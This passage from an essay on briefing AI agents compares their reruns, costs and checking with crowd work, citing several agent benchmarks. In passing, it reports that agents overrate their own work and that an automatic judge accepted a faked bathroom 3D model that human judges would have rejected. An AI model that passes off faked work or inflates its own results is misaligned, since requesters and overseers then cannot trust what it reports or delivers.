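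The test's design also leaves out most problems with conveying intent. The professional who had done the job supplied the brief. The researchers asked for any missing material and dropped projects that needed contact with the client. The judges imagined a reasonable client rather than the person who had ordered the work, so an agent would have passed even if it chose a sensible style that the real client hated.

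By contrast, Pu and colleagues used only tasks that agents could do or nearly do. On one set of these tasks, removing one or two details from the brief roughly halved the success rate. How much a better brief helps therefore depends on whether the agent can do the task at all.

The crowd research on clear briefs should become more relevant to agents as their skills improve. Suppose an agent misreads one brief in ten and a misreading always ruins the result. If the agent has the skill for 2.5% of jobs, perfect briefs would raise its success rate from 2.25% to 2.5%. If it has the skill for 41.3%, they would raise the rate from about 37% to 41.3%, adding about 16 times as many finished jobs as in the first case.

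Jobs inside an organisation depend more on background that isn't in the brief. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, for which the agents had to gather context themselves, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October scored 65% on average. A month later, none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026). These scores reflect lack of skill as well as missing context.

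Requesters who are used to working with people may misjudge which jobs an agent can do. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did at least as well on projects that had taken professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, both of which a professional can do quickly. A trial run with an agent should therefore include every kind of step in the job, even those trivial for a person.

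When an agent's work is wrong, the requester can often find the cause by adding the missing detail to the brief and running the job again. If the new result is right, the original brief was incomplete. If the agent makes the same mistake even with that detail, more explanation probably won't help. Running this test with a crowd worker meant paying someone a second time.

### Cheap reruns and scarce attention

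The cost of a rerun depends on the job and the model. The coding runs in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues were cheap, but the strongest models cost much more on hard tasks. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in a set of standard tests. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 for each freelance project.

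| Job | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task (Gloaguen and colleagues) | $0.12–1.50 | $1.20–15 |
| Standard test task, Claude Fable 5.2 | $26.54 | $265 |
| Freelance project, Claude Fable 5 at the spending limit | $150 | $1,500 |
| Freelance project, human professional (median) | $200 | $2,000 |

AI agents cost so little for small jobs that requesters can use several methods few could afford with crowd workers. The shop owner can have all 300 emails summarised, correct the brief and have them all summarised again. The owner can also delete a sentence from the brief and rerun the job to see whether that sentence matters. Crowd workers would have expected full pay for every round, including those spoiled by a bad brief. For a large project with an expensive model, ten attempts cost more than hiring a professional, so a small trial run is still better.

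The requester's time hasn't become cheaper. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, judges took an average of 11.4 minutes to assess one piece of work. At $30 an hour, that is $5.70, or $57 for ten. If a coding result took as long to assess, assessing even the most expensive one in the table would cost nearly four times as much as producing it. Ten agents working at the same time could finish in 45 minutes, but assessing their work one piece at a time would take nearly two hours. The judges also had a professional's version for comparison, and a requester doesn't.

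Some participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues planned as if their own time didn't matter. One treated the agents as free and had several pairs compete to produce the version she would like best. Another suggested letting an AI do all ten possible projects and then looking at the results. But four participants wanted regular check-ins, partly to slow the AI down so they could keep up.

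Requesters can hand some of the checking to another agent. The Center for AI Safety had a critic agent check each piece of work against the brief, and the first agent revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center reports that this improved the results, partly because agents tend to overrate their own work. Using an agent as the critic makes detailed feedback affordable, whereas an expert's comments in the Shepherd experiment cost about eight times as much as the reviews the expert commented on.

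An agent is less reliable than a person at deciding whether the work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it accepted earlier models' work at the same overall rate as human judges. The automatic judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it accepted would have failed with the human judges. The Center attributes this to the judge's difficulty using professional software, which it would have needed to open the bathroom's 3D model and discover the fake.

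Better software skills would help a judge catch that kind of fake, but not a mistake that comes from the brief. Like the first agent, a critic given only the brief can't tell that the shop owner wants to hear about hot plugs. The owner can let the critic check for spelling, length and missing product names, and personally review a few summaries of unusual emails, where only the owner knows the right answer.
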